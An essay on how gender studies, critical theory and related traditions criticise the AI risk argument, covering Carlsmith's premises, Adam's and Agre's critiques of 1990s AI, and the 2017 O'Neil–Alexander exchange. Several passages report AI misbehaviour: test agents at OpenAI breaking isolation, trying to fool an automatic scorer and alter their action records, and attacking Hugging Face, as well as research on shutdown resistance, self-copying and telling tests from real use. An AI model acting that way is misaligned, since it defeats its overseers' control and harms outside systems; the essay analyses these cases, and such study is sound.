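# Gender Studies and Critical Theory on AI Risk, and Whether the Criticism Meets the Technical Argument

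## The argument for AI risk and the theories used to criticise it

The conclusion of the AI risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently disempower or kill humanity. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the argument largely in the 2000s and 2010s, and governments now sponsor regular reviews of the evidence on this and other dangers of AI. Since the 1990s, scholars in gender studies, feminist philosophy, critical theory and decolonial theory have asked who makes predictions about AI, what in those people's history or interests might explain the predictions, whom the predictions leave out and whom they benefit. Defenders of the AI risk argument tend to reply that this describes the people who make the argument without answering it. That reply is sometimes right, depending on which part of the argument, if any, a critic means to challenge.

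### Five premises

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known version. Its subject is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a more guarded version in six steps and assigned rough probabilities to them. Boiled down, the reasoning has five premises:

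1. People will build systems that match or exceed humans at most cognitive work.
2. These systems will act as agents that pursue goals over long periods.
3. Training does not reliably give such systems the goals their makers intend.
4. For most goals, keeping power and avoiding shutdown is useful.
5. People could fail to stop a system that behaves accordingly.

The conclusion can be worrying even if none of the premises is certain. Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and he called the estimate highly unstable. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of the premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. A critic who shows that one premise is half as likely as assumed has therefore halved the estimated risk, which is significant but does not refute the argument.

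Carlsmith's sixth step is the value judgement that disempowerment of this sort would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The five premises leave this judgement out because their conclusion is only that AI could take power from humanity or kill everyone. Critics who ask which humans hold power now are often questioning that judgement.

Premise 1 requires less than Bostrom's superintelligence. Carlsmith requires only that machines outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. He estimated a probability of about 65% that, by 2070, it would be feasible to build systems with such abilities that also plan and understand their own situation. The broadest review of AI capabilities in early 2026 is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),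 which drew on more than 100 experts. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The same systems had trouble counting the objects in a picture. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow down, continue at a steady pace or accelerate dramatically in the years to 2030.

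In premise 2, an agent is a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith does not use the word to imply an inner life. A system qualifies if people can predict it well by treating it as a planner. In 2021 he thought that existing systems lacked either this kind of planning or an understanding of their strategic situation. He also warned that forecasters have a poor record when they infer that machines will need planning for a task because humans do. He still expected people to build agents, mainly because they are useful. Running a company or an experiment involves choosing actions by their likely results, and people will pay for machines that can do it.

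That expectation has held up well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest details here come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Outside researchers wrote it after working on OpenAI's premises for six days. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others. Their work was goal-directed and went on for days.

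Premise 3 rests on the argument that developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can score well on it without doing what they want. Carlsmith's examples include a program that steered a boat in a racing game. Its developers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect measure, a system could learn the wrong goal, because training selects for good behaviour and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. If every maze in training has a green arrow at its exit, a system that always gets out may have learned to look for exits or for green arrows, and its developers can't tell which until it faces a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

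The July incident fits this pattern. The agents that began it had mostly been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they tried to fool the automatic scorer. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. The cause is less clear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR acknowledges that its own account is limited because OpenAI set the scope and could make redactions, and because there was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

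Tests of AI systems are getting harder to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) still listed a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as a precondition of the danger. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that tests before release could therefore miss dangerous abilities.

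Premise 4 is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed aims that help with almost any other aim: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, and acquiring technology and resources. The so-called power-seeking theorem states a related claim mathematically. Carlsmith illustrates the premise with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide and seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. But he insists that the premise is an empirical claim about the systems people are likely to build. As a possible exception, he describes a program that runs an electricity grid and wrongly supplies one town while neglecting another, but never considers any plan for gaining power. He thinks this premise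 is one of the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Evidence on this is accumulating unevenly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several recent experiments on whether systems copy themselves or resist shutdown, and treats these behaviours as precursors that researchers can track. The agents in the July incident sought information about the scorer and ways to alter the records of their own actions, both plainly useful for passing a test by cheating. But some also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with any simple picture of machines bent on self-preservation.

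On premise 5, Carlsmith thinks people may well stop a system that seeks power, because weak systems will misbehave where someone can catch them, and such "warning shots" should prompt a response. But he doubts that this is enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies developers can detect, and more capable systems will give fewer warnings because they can better predict what people will notice. Financial incentives and competition also make it hard to leave a useful system switched off.

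The February review defines failure here strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a failure. The later July incident does not meet the definition either, because the agents' activity wound down after many of their runs ended. Premise 5 has the least direct evidence of the five premises. It also depends most on what people do, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* includes the possibility that somebody deliberately releases a highly autonomous system.

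### What the critical traditions ask

Most of the critics work in traditions that start from a question about knowledge, namely who gets to describe the world for everyone else. They did not go straight to premise 5, even though it concerns companies, states and rivalries, which social theorists ordinarily study.

Gender studies is the study of how societies classify people, traits and activities as masculine or feminine, and how this affects work, authority and esteem. Because people rarely notice assumptions that flatter them, scholars who apply it to a science ask whether ideas about masculinity have influenced which problems seem serious and which abilities count as intelligence.

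Feminist epistemology is the study of how gender and social position affect what people know and whom others accept as a knower. Its central concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, is situated knowledge, meaning knowledge that reflects the particular perspective of the knower. Donna Haraway introduced the phrase in her essay "Situated Knowledges" (1988). *Feminist Epistemologies*, a textbook chapter from Seneca Polytechnic, explains that there may be universal truths, but no human being perceives them with a "view from nowhere". This is a more modest claim than the one readers often take from the phrase, that truth differs from group to group. On that modest reading, the AI risk argument can be situated and also sound, but readers can't presume that its forecast about "humanity" was made from no particular perspective.

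Standpoint theory goes further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists its three claims: what people know depends on their social position; marginalised groups are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions; and research, above all research on power, should begin with their lives. For example, a live-in servant has to understand both her own household and her employer's, while her employer needs to understand only one. People in her position develop a standpoint together, by comparing and criticising what they have seen, so being a servant is not enough to have one.

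This advantage is most plausible for questions about power between people, such as which institutions would really restrain an AI company, and those questions bear on premise 5. It is much less plausible that a social position helps anyone judge whether a training method instils the intended goals. Feminist thinkers themselves disagree about how much to trust the sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attitudes ranging from deep ambivalence to enthusiasm, with Virginia Woolf's remark that science "is not sexless" at the sceptical end.

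The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "critical theory". The narrow sense refers to the work of the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers and social scientists in the Marxist tradition who gathered around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in the 1930s. The broad sense covers any theory that studies how ideas express or serve power relations, including feminist, critical race and decolonial theory. Some people also use the term for post-structuralists such as Michel Foucault. Max Horkheimer, who directed the institute, set out the school's programme in 1937. He argued that traditional theory describes the existing social order and takes it as given, while critical theory also examines the circumstances of its own origin and aims at emancipation as well as knowledge.

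This gives critical theorists a principled reason not to argue on the terms they are given. Jürgen Habermas, of the Frankfurt School's second generation, held that a technocratic ideology turns questions about how people want to live into technical problems with narrow solutions. A theorist who thinks this has happened with AI will want to explain why people are asking for the probability of premise 3, rather than begin by estimating it.

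Decolonial theorists study how colonial ways of ranking people and knowledge have outlived colonial rule. Like postcolonial theorists, they usually criticise a picture of history in which modern Europe drives progress and everyone else lags behind. They ask whose past and future are being treated as those of the whole species, because this picture has done harm before. Theories of racial hierarchy and of development helped to justify slavery and empire, and many who held them believed they were describing facts.

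### Four kinds of criticism

The criticisms from these traditions would show different things if they were true. Suppose a firm of engineers warns the people in a valley that their dam may burst.

A villager who has drilled into the ground makes a premise objection when she says the dam stands on granite, not limestone as the engineers assumed. If she is right, a step in their reasoning is false or less likely. A premise objection to the AI risk argument has to make one of its five premises less credible.

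Another villager points out that the firm sells dam repairs and has given the same warning in every valley it has visited. He argues that the engineers believe the warning, or at least give it, for reasons unconnected with the state of the dam, so the warning is poor evidence. This is a debunking argument, and it doesn't address the ground itself.

A third critic does not dispute the warning, but objects that the engineers counted the houses below the dam and left out the families whose fields the reservoir flooded. This is a scope objection, which concerns harms or people that a field of study omits, and it can be right even if all the engineers' premises are true.

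The last villager has noticed that frightened neighbours are selling their land cheaply to a relative of the firm's owner. He is raising an effects objection, a claim that making the argument has bad consequences whether or not the argument is sound.

These categories overlap. An omission can weaken a premise, as it would if the engineers had overlooked a crew that inspects the dam every week. The argument's effects can also change how likely its premises are, sometimes in an unexpected direction. If warnings about powerful AI lead companies to race to build it, the warnings have bad effects and also make premise 5 more likely.

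Frankfurt School theorists have their own reasons for combining these kinds of criticism. On one influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Raymond Geuss and Rahel Jaeggi, an ideology involves false or distorted beliefs, helps to keep relations of domination in place, and is produced by social conditions in ways that believers do not see. These three features correspond roughly to criticism of a premise, criticism of effects and debunking criticism. A theorist who calls the fear of AI an ideology is therefore usually making all three charges. Each charge needs its own evidence, and the other two provide no evidence that the beliefs behind the fear are false.

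### The genetic fallacy and what debunking can do

Concluding that a claim is false solely because of its origin is an example of the genetic fallacy, which the chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines as advocating a conclusion on the basis of origin alone. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, says the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term. It gives the example of Nazi Germany's restrictions on smoking. Their Nazi origin does not show that restricting smoking is a mistake, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that tobacco is harmful.

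A debunking argument need not make this error. *An Argumentation Scheme for Debunking Arguments* (2025), a blog post, sets out the usual form. The first premise is that the best explanation of someone's belief is a process that is insensitive to whether the belief is true. The second is that there is no independent evidence for the belief or for the reliability of the process. The conclusion is that one should suspend judgement, or at least lower one's confidence. This conclusion is about whether the belief is justified, and the belief may still be true.

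Most people have to rely on testimony to judge AI risk. Suppose a reader cannot assess the five premises herself and starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. (The numbers here are invented.) She then learns that many AI researchers are worried. If they would be worried with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, their worry is four times as likely if the danger is real, and she should raise her estimate to about 31%. Now a critic convinces her that people with this education, who work at these companies and read these novels, would be worried with probability 0.8 either way. Their worry is then no longer evidence of danger, so she returns to 10%, but the critic has given her no reason to drop to zero.

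Kevin Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* explains how the origin of a belief can be relevant to whether it is true. People often argue that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why anyone holds it. That argument already relies on a claim about the belief's origin, so a critic who offers a better explanation is giving a relevant answer. Someone who defends the argument for AI risk by pointing out that many experts are worried therefore cannot object when a critic asks why those experts are worried.

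A critic who finds a motive behind the worry about AI must still show that the worry would have arisen in much the same form without the danger. A motive alone proves little, because a man whose house once burned down may be unusually afraid of fire and also unusually quick to smell smoke. The same test applies to people who dismiss the danger, some of whom have money in AI companies.

Debunking also works better against some of the support for the five premises than against the rest. Carlsmith's 5% is one man's judgement, which he describes as rough, so facts about him and the people around him bear on how far to trust it. Debunking works less well against the transcripts from July 2026. The researchers' concerns influenced what they looked for, but the agents' messages did not depend on anyone being afraid of finding them.

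In 2016 the writer Maciej Cegłowski remarked that AI believers in Silicon Valley seem to be following Bostrom's list of convergent aims themselves, as a "quasi-sociopathic checklist". If the remark is accurate, it gives some reason to doubt their view of AI, since people may misjudge machines by imagining them to be like themselves. Carlsmith considers it as an objection to premise 4, namely that the desire for power comes from a particular culture that machines will not share. He replies to objections of this type that the premise rests on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, and is not inferred from how humans behave. To refute it, a critic must show that power would not be useful to such systems, or that developers can easily train them not to seek it.

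## Alison Adam and Philip Agre on the AI systems of their day (1995–1998)

In the 1990s Alison Adam and Philip Agre criticised AI by examining how particular programs worked. Adam, who worked in a computing department in Manchester, asked whose knowledge the programs contained. Agre, who had taken a doctorate at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before becoming a social scientist, asked why AI researchers saw plans behind everything people do. They were writing about how a machine could come to know things and act on goals, not about AI taking power from humanity. But the first two premises of the AI risk argument depend on those two abilities.

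### Cyc, Soar and the people behind them

Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising AI since at least 1972, mainly by questioning whether it could succeed. In *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, Adam and Furnival (1995) complained that this debate did not address race, class or gender. Adam pursued the complaint in *A Feminist Critique of Artificial Intelligence* the same year and then in a book, *Artificial Knowing* (1998).

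Her main example was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Many AI programs of the time were expert systems, which combined a store of facts about one field, such as medicine, with rules for drawing conclusions from them. They failed badly outside their field. Adam and Furnival mention medical programs that asked male patients whether they were pregnant. Lenat tried to fix this by having engineers type in, one statement at a time, the common knowledge that a person needs to understand a one-volume encyclopaedia, for example that if someone is in Manchester, their left foot is too, or that a driver who is less than five miles an hour over the speed limit is unlikely to get a ticket. Lenat hoped that by 1999 nobody would think of owning a computer without Cyc.

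He and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that everyone shared this knowledge, from professors and waitresses to small children. But people disagree, so Cyc needed a way to store conflicting claims. Its engineers tagged minority views as beliefs and recorded who held them. Untagged statements counted as knowledge and belonged to a category the engineers named "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe".

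The label made it fairly clear that Cyc had a point of view, so Adam focused on how the design treated it. Philosophers traditionally analyse knowledge in the form "S knows that p", where S could be anybody. Adam argued that S in Cyc was a middle-class professional man, and that the design made him hard to notice by tagging only other people's opinions.

So far Adam has only pointed out where the statements came from, and a narrow group can produce true statements. The speeding rule supports her criticism better. Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, recount her answer to it: if a driver's sex, age, race and type of car also affect the chance of a ticket, then speed alone is not enough to predict one. The rule would be unreliable for some of the drivers it was supposed to cover, and the engineers may have missed this because it worked for people like them. Adam found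 this possible mistake by asking who had stated the rule and examining the rule itself.

Adam and Furnival are less convincing when they suggest that Cyc might come to contain norms about how women or people of different races ought to behave. They give no example of such an entry, and they acknowledge that Cyc's builders could equally design it to expose unfairness.

Adam's second example was Soar, a program that Allen Newell founded. Soar treats thinking as a search. It starts from a description of the current state of a problem and uses IF-THEN rules to choose operations that change the state until it matches the goal. Its designers took its strategies from studies of how people solve problems. Adam found that the people studied were a few technically educated young men, "probably middle-class, probably white", who had worked on rather unnatural tasks at an American university in the late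 1960s and early 1970s. Keyes and Creel identify them as undergraduates at the Carnegie Institute of Technology.

Soar's designers treated the identity of these students as irrelevant to a general theory of problem-solving. Adam was right that this was an assumption, but showing that it was false would require results from other people on the same tasks. Her complaint about the tasks themselves seems stronger to me than her complaint about the students.

 

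According to York University's *Expert Systems*, Adam argued that Soar could solve a chess problem but would break down if someone asked it for the most efficient way to cook and fetch the children from school. Chess has a fixed set of legal moves and a definite end, while most household work has neither. A theory of problem-solving that starts from puzzles may leave out much of what people do all day, regardless of who solves the puzzles.

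Adam also proposed programs of her own. Legal expert systems usually estimated whether a case would succeed. Hers would show the user similar past cases and let her decide whether to go ahead. Adam and Furnival also developed a prototype adviser on sex discrimination law. Another proposal was a language program modelled on how women repair misunderstandings in conversation. Adam acknowledged that its model of women's speech was white, middle-class and Anglo-American, so it had the same problem she had found in Cyc. A 2018 hoax paper on feminism and superintelligence later used her work.

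### How Pengi played without a plan

Agre criticized the assumption that people and machines act by making plans and then carrying them out. AI researchers took this assumption largely from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), in which the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram compared a plan to a computer program.

A typical planning system had two parts, a planner and an executive. The planner received a goal and a description of the initial situation, and worked out a sequence of elementary actions that would provably lead from that situation to the goal. In a simulated world of toy blocks, the goal might be to have block A on block B, and one of the actions would be PUT-ON(A,B). The executive performed the actions in order. Agre and Chapman (1988) wrote in *What are plans for?* that "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb".

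Agre and Chapman had four objections to this design. The computation needed to find a plan becomes unmanageable as the simulated world becomes more realistic. Other agents change the world while the executive is working through its list. A dumb executive needs every detail specified in advance, and real activity has too many details for that. Finally, the executive has to work out which object in front of it is A, which is easy if everything has a bar code but much harder with luggage at an airport. Some researchers let the executive call for a new plan when it ran into trouble, which Agre and Chapman compared to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction.

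Their alternative was Pengi, a program that David Chapman, a fellow student, wrote with some help from Agre. Agre and Chapman (1987) presented it in *Pengi* as a demonstration that very simple machinery could produce "apparently planful activity". Pengi played the commercial video game Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees try to kill it. The penguin and the bees can kick the blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills any bee or penguin it hits.

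Pengi used representations such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which refers to different bees at different times, whereas a conventional program would have given each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34. In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) called this deictic representation, which picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what the agent is doing. According to Lee Spector's course notes, *Situated Activity*, the program thereby avoids the large number of combinations involved in matching general rules to particular named individuals.

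Agre and Chapman work through a position in which no ice block lines up with the bee. One block, the-projectile-cube, would be directly above the bee if it were further to the right, and another block, the-stop-cube, is in the right place to stop it there. A planner would produce a plan with four steps: go to the left side of the-projectile-cube, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it again. Pengi may well make the same four moves, but it chooses each one afresh:

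1. No block lines up with the bee, but Pengi's visual system detects the useful arrangement of the two blocks. Pengi moves the penguin to the left side of the-projectile-cube.
2. The penguin is now beside the-projectile-cube, and the-stop-cube is still in place. Pengi kicks the block to the right, and it slides until it hits the-stop-cube.
3. A block now lines up with the bee, but the penguin is not in position to kick it. Pengi moves the penguin to the top of the block, since the bee may still be in line when it gets there.
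4. The penguin is next to a block that lines up with the bee, with nothing in between. Pengi kicks it.

An executive would make the fourth move because it had reached step four of its plan, whereas Pengi makes it because the current arrangement of the screen indicates that the kick will probably kill the bee. If the bee wanders off after the second move, the executive has to request a new plan, while Pengi responds to the new position. Pengi does look ahead, because some of the arrangements it detects predict what will happen after a kick, but it does not store the sequence of four moves anywhere.

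Matthew Ginsberg also criticized Pengi on technical grounds. He argued that systems of this sort would need a response for every combination of sensor readings, and that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the world has enough structure for a system to ignore most differences between situations. He supported this with a new program, Blockhead, which he wrote in a day and which copies a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10<sup>56</sup> possible arrangements. Blockhead could act correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 logic gates, because it tracked a few marked places and ignored everything else. Chapman conceded that Pengi could play only one game, did not improve with practice and was blind to some new situations. He also accepted that many tasks require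 plans.

### Why criticism had to come as a program

Chapman had answered an argument with a program, the kind of answer AI researchers accepted. Agre had less success when he tried to explain to colleagues, in terms he had learned from Martin Heidegger and sociology, why he thought the field misunderstood everyday activity. They replied that if his approach was better, he should use it to write better programs. In "Toward a Critical Technical Practice", Agre (1997) tries to work out what was wrong with this reply.

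Part of his explanation concerns the word "planning", which as a technical term refers to particular data structures and procedures, but as a description of human life covers any behaviour with some order or purpose. AI researchers moved between these meanings without noticing, so when Agre denied that people live by executing plans, his colleagues thought he was denying that people act coherently at all. Writing the program Pengi did not settle the matter either, because anyone could redescribe it as having knowledge and carrying out plans, and conclude that it was nothing new. Critics therefore had to state their disagreement in the vocabulary they objected to.

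Agre also thought AI researchers switched between science and engineering. They made claims about knowledge and learning, which outsiders can ordinarily dispute on the evidence. When somebody disputed them, the researchers answered as engineers, who judge by whose system performs better.

Agre did not accuse them of bad faith, because he had shared the habit. For a long time he could read philosophy only as a specification for a machine. He also did not explain AI by who paid for it. A foundation run largely by scientists from an American nuclear weapons laboratory funded about five years of his graduate study, and it knowingly supported several students who opposed militarism. In his view, AI researchers and the military both saw the world as one large technical system, and this agreement left individual researchers free to pursue odd ideas. But he suspected that Pengi was popular partly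 because the military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots. His use of this history is more careful than the usual charge that funders get the conclusions they want.

The demand for a working program has some merit, since argument can't fix a broken one, and Agre partly agreed with it. On reflection, he decided for technical reasons that Pengi was not the clear alternative he had hoped for. It viewed the game from above, as though from infinitely far away, and because it had no body, any part of the screen might matter at any moment. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, likewise sees Agre's lasting contribution as pressing technical researchers to examine their own work, more than as producing a workable AI built on Heidegger's philosophy.

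Critical technical practice, the term in Agre's title, combines building systems with criticising the assumptions behind them. Agre advises a critic who thinks a project has human nature wrong to work out what practical trouble the mistake should cause, then look for that trouble. This advice is good but incomplete, because if the trouble does not appear, Agre suggests asking why people have overlooked it and does not mention that the critic might be wrong.

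### What carries over to systems that learn

Most AI now extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data instead of depending on statements that engineers write by hand. This changes what the criticism of the 1990s can establish.

Dreyfus, Adam and Agre all gave reasons to doubt that explicit rules and plans would produce anything like human intelligence. That doubt has held up well. Work on rule-based systems stalled. Cyc, due in the mid-1990s, was not ready for commercial use until 2016, according to Keyes and Creel. But premise 1 does not specify a method. The systems that had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics by early 2026 did so by learning from data, so an objection to hand-written rules no longer makes premise 1 much less likely.

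Adam's question about whose knowledge a system contains has held up better. Keyes and Creel point out that machine learning relies on large free sources such as Wikipedia, Flickr and copies of the public web, which represent some people much more fully than others. They doubt that broader data is enough to fix this. Technology companies have used complaints about biased facial recognition to justify bringing more people into their surveillance systems. Keyes and Creel prefer to explore federated learning, in which participants help train a model without handing their data to a central owner.

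Premise 3 holds that training does not reliably give systems the goals their makers intend. Adam's worry would remain even if training were perfectly reliable, because a system could do exactly what its makers intended and still treat their outlook as everyone's. Her criticism is therefore a scope objection. It adds a problem to the ones alignment researchers study, without making premise 3 any more or less likely.

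Agre's work bears on premise 2, which says that AI systems will act as agents with long-term goals. Pengi might pass Carlsmith's test for an agent, because treating it as a planner predicts its play fairly well, yet it neither modelled the world nor made plans. This matters for premise 4, because a system that searches for means to its ends might discover that avoiding shutdown is one of them. Pengi went after bees, but nothing in its design could have led it to that discovery. Goal-directed behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that a machine will seek power.

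Agre's criticism is still a good reason to ask what people mean when they say that a system has a plan, but it gives little reason to reject premise 2 for recent systems. Agre and Chapman thought that a capable agent uses a plan as people use directions, interpreting it in light of what they find on the way. Three people who did not know the area reached a Boston subway station from Agre's flat with a single sentence of directions, although it omitted a detour around a fence and one of the streets it named had no sign nearby. Agre and Chapman suggested that a more advanced Pengi might use plans in natural language. AI agents that write each other instructions, as those in the July 2026 incident did, look more like this than like the old planners.

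### Whether the humanities have kept up

Agre asked for work from critics as well as from engineers. Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, observes that amid anxiety about the ethics of AI, people often read critical technical practice as an appeal about engineers. Some humanities scholars now complain that their own colleagues criticise current models without studying how they work.

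The literary scholar Leif Weatherby argues in *Language Machines* (2025) that the humanities have misunderstood large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He calls the error "remainder humanism", which means separating the human from the machine and defending whatever seems to be left on the human side. He thinks the models produce language and culture and do not simulate thought. He also thinks humanities scholars already have suitable theories for studying this output, particularly the structuralist view that signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs.

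The philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton has made a related case in the magazine *Noema*. In "The Model Is the Message" (2022), he and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that AI had developed faster than the vocabulary for discussing it. In "The Five Stages of AI Grief" (2024), Bratton compared common reactions to AI with the stages of grief, beginning with denial. That comparison is itself a debunking argument. It may explain why some people dismiss AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about what a model can't do.

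Weatherby's charge is easier to check, by reading his colleagues' work. Keyes and Creel are a partial counterexample, since they examine specific techniques for training models and protecting privacy. They also support the related complaint that feminist critics of AI often analyse existing systems but rarely try to design new ones.

Scholars who study who owns the data, or who does the low-paid work behind AI, can fairly answer that their questions don't depend on the details of a model's design. But a scholar who also claims that AI systems will never match human abilities is disputing premise 1, and needs evidence about what those systems do.

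## Cathy O'Neil, Scott Alexander and whether a critic must answer the argument (2017)

Agre's colleagues wanted him to answer them with a program. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and writer, faced a different demand after the magazine Boston Review published her essay "Know Thy Futurist" on 4 October 2017. She sorted people who make predictions about technology into four groups and described the race, sex and wealth of each. Five days later, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that she had not discussed whether any of the predictions were true. Benjamin Hoffman, another blogger, then argued that she might have been right to leave that out.

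### Four kinds of futurist

O'Neil asks two things about a futurist. One is whether they believe in a singularity, which she describes as a moment when technology improves so fast that it transcends its original purpose and even its nature. The other is whether the future excites or worries them. The answers give four groups:

- People who believe in a singularity and welcome it, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. O'Neil describes them as mostly young or middle-aged white men who "have never been oppressed" and who are already in the richest 0.1 percent.
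- People who believe in a singularity and fear it. She includes readers of LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky created, and some effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money. Most are men, but there are more women than among the enthusiasts.
- People who don't talk about a singularity but promote technology for a living, as conference speakers or corporate futurists. They are not very rich but would like to be, and there are more women still.
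- People who don't believe in a singularity and are worried anyway. This is O'Neil's own group, and she describes it as "majority women, gay men, and people of color", with no money and little influence.

The people who make the AI risk argument are in the second group. O'Neil finds them sympathetic but "woefully simplistic" about current human problems. Her favourite example of their thinking is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures people who imagined it but did not help create it. She also quotes a calculation from Bostrom's institute that a minuscule reduction in existential risk is worth more than billions of lives. Neither example addresses the five premises. The calculation concerns how much a tiny change in probability matters when the stakes are enormous, but Carlsmith's estimates of the danger were far from tiny.

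O'Neil wrote the essay to help readers understand the motives and backgrounds of futurists, "however unscientifically", rather than to make a forecast. She wanted them to do so before a political struggle over whose idea of the future should win, between technology oligarchs who want flying cars and eternal life and gig workers who want affordable health care. Google, IBM, Ford and the US Department of Defense all employ futurists, so futurists' beliefs could matter even if they were silly.

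O'Neil's main positive claim is about present harms. She says personality tests screen out qualified job applicants and crime-risk scores persuade judges to pass longer sentences, so she sees no need to imagine future suffering. This is an objection about scope, and it could be right whatever happens with superintelligence. O'Neil gives no figures for the make-up of her four groups, and her scheme is easy to oversimplify. *Know Thy Futurist*, a summary on e-flux's arts forum, casts rich white men as the optimists and marginalised people as the sceptics and pessimists, which leaves out the mostly male group that fears AI.

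### Alexander's objection

*In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), a post on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, restates O'Neil's case roughly as follows: three of the groups contain too many white men, and the fourth contains mostly women, gay men and people of colour, so the fourth group is right and there will be no singularity. That would be a clear case of the genetic fallacy. Alexander says he looked for a further argument and found none.

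O'Neil never draws this inference, but she calls the other groups' ideas "sci-fi fantasies" and existential risks "unlikely" without giving a technical reason for either judgement. Alexander is right about that omission, even if he supplied the bad argument himself.

Some of his other complaints are wrong about the essay. He applies O'Neil's jokes about expensive wine and sex-starved teenagers to all believers in a singularity, though she aimed them only at the enthusiasts. He accuses her of listing better quality of life through medicine among the things that only white men could want. She presents it as what the enthusiasts talk about in public, as opposed to what she thinks they want in private. He also quotes her remark that Elon Musk probably belongs with the enthusiasts, but omits her decision to put him with the worried.

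Alexander's argument is stronger when he questions whether the groups are enemies. People concerned mainly with superintelligence organised the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, which gave a good deal of time to algorithmic bias. He says all the participants signed principles calling for work on both problems. He compares the supposed conflict to one between climate scientists who study flooded cities and those who study hurricanes.

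Alexander's best point answers a claim O'Neil does make about the future. She writes that, for the average person, a singularity would be no different from a world in which algorithms already sort them among the losers. Alexander replies that in a bad singularity the average person would be dead. O'Neil could have defended a narrower claim, for example that a worker whose employer's software keeps her poor gains nothing from learning that the software is unintelligent. That claim is true, but it doesn't apply to a machine that kills her.

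Others have made Alexander's demand since. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, begins by setting aside the author and the cultural moment. If a book claims that everyone is going to die, it argues, "the only question that matters" is whether the book is correct. This seems right for a reader who wants to know how worried to be, but it is too strict as a rule for everybody. A journalist can usefully find out who pays futurists without first deciding whether their forecasts are any good.

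### Hoffman's defence of distrust

Hoffman agreed with Alexander that O'Neil does not engage with the content of futurists' arguments. In *Defense Against Discourse* he wrote that he used to find this sort of thing "inexplicable and annoying" and now found it "sad but reasonable".

Alexander knows many people who mean what they say and will change their lives because of an argument. Hoffman thinks that in most people's experience, someone making an abstract argument is probably trying to build a coalition, and anyone who takes such arguments at face value is easy to exploit. He therefore thinks it is safer for them to ask whether the speaker is a friend, and to judge this by signs that are hard to fake.

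Hoffman borrows an image from a discussion between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Wei Dai. They imagined machines that could argue persuasively for any conclusion, so that a secure web browser might block text from untrusted sources. He suggests that most people already need such a filter.

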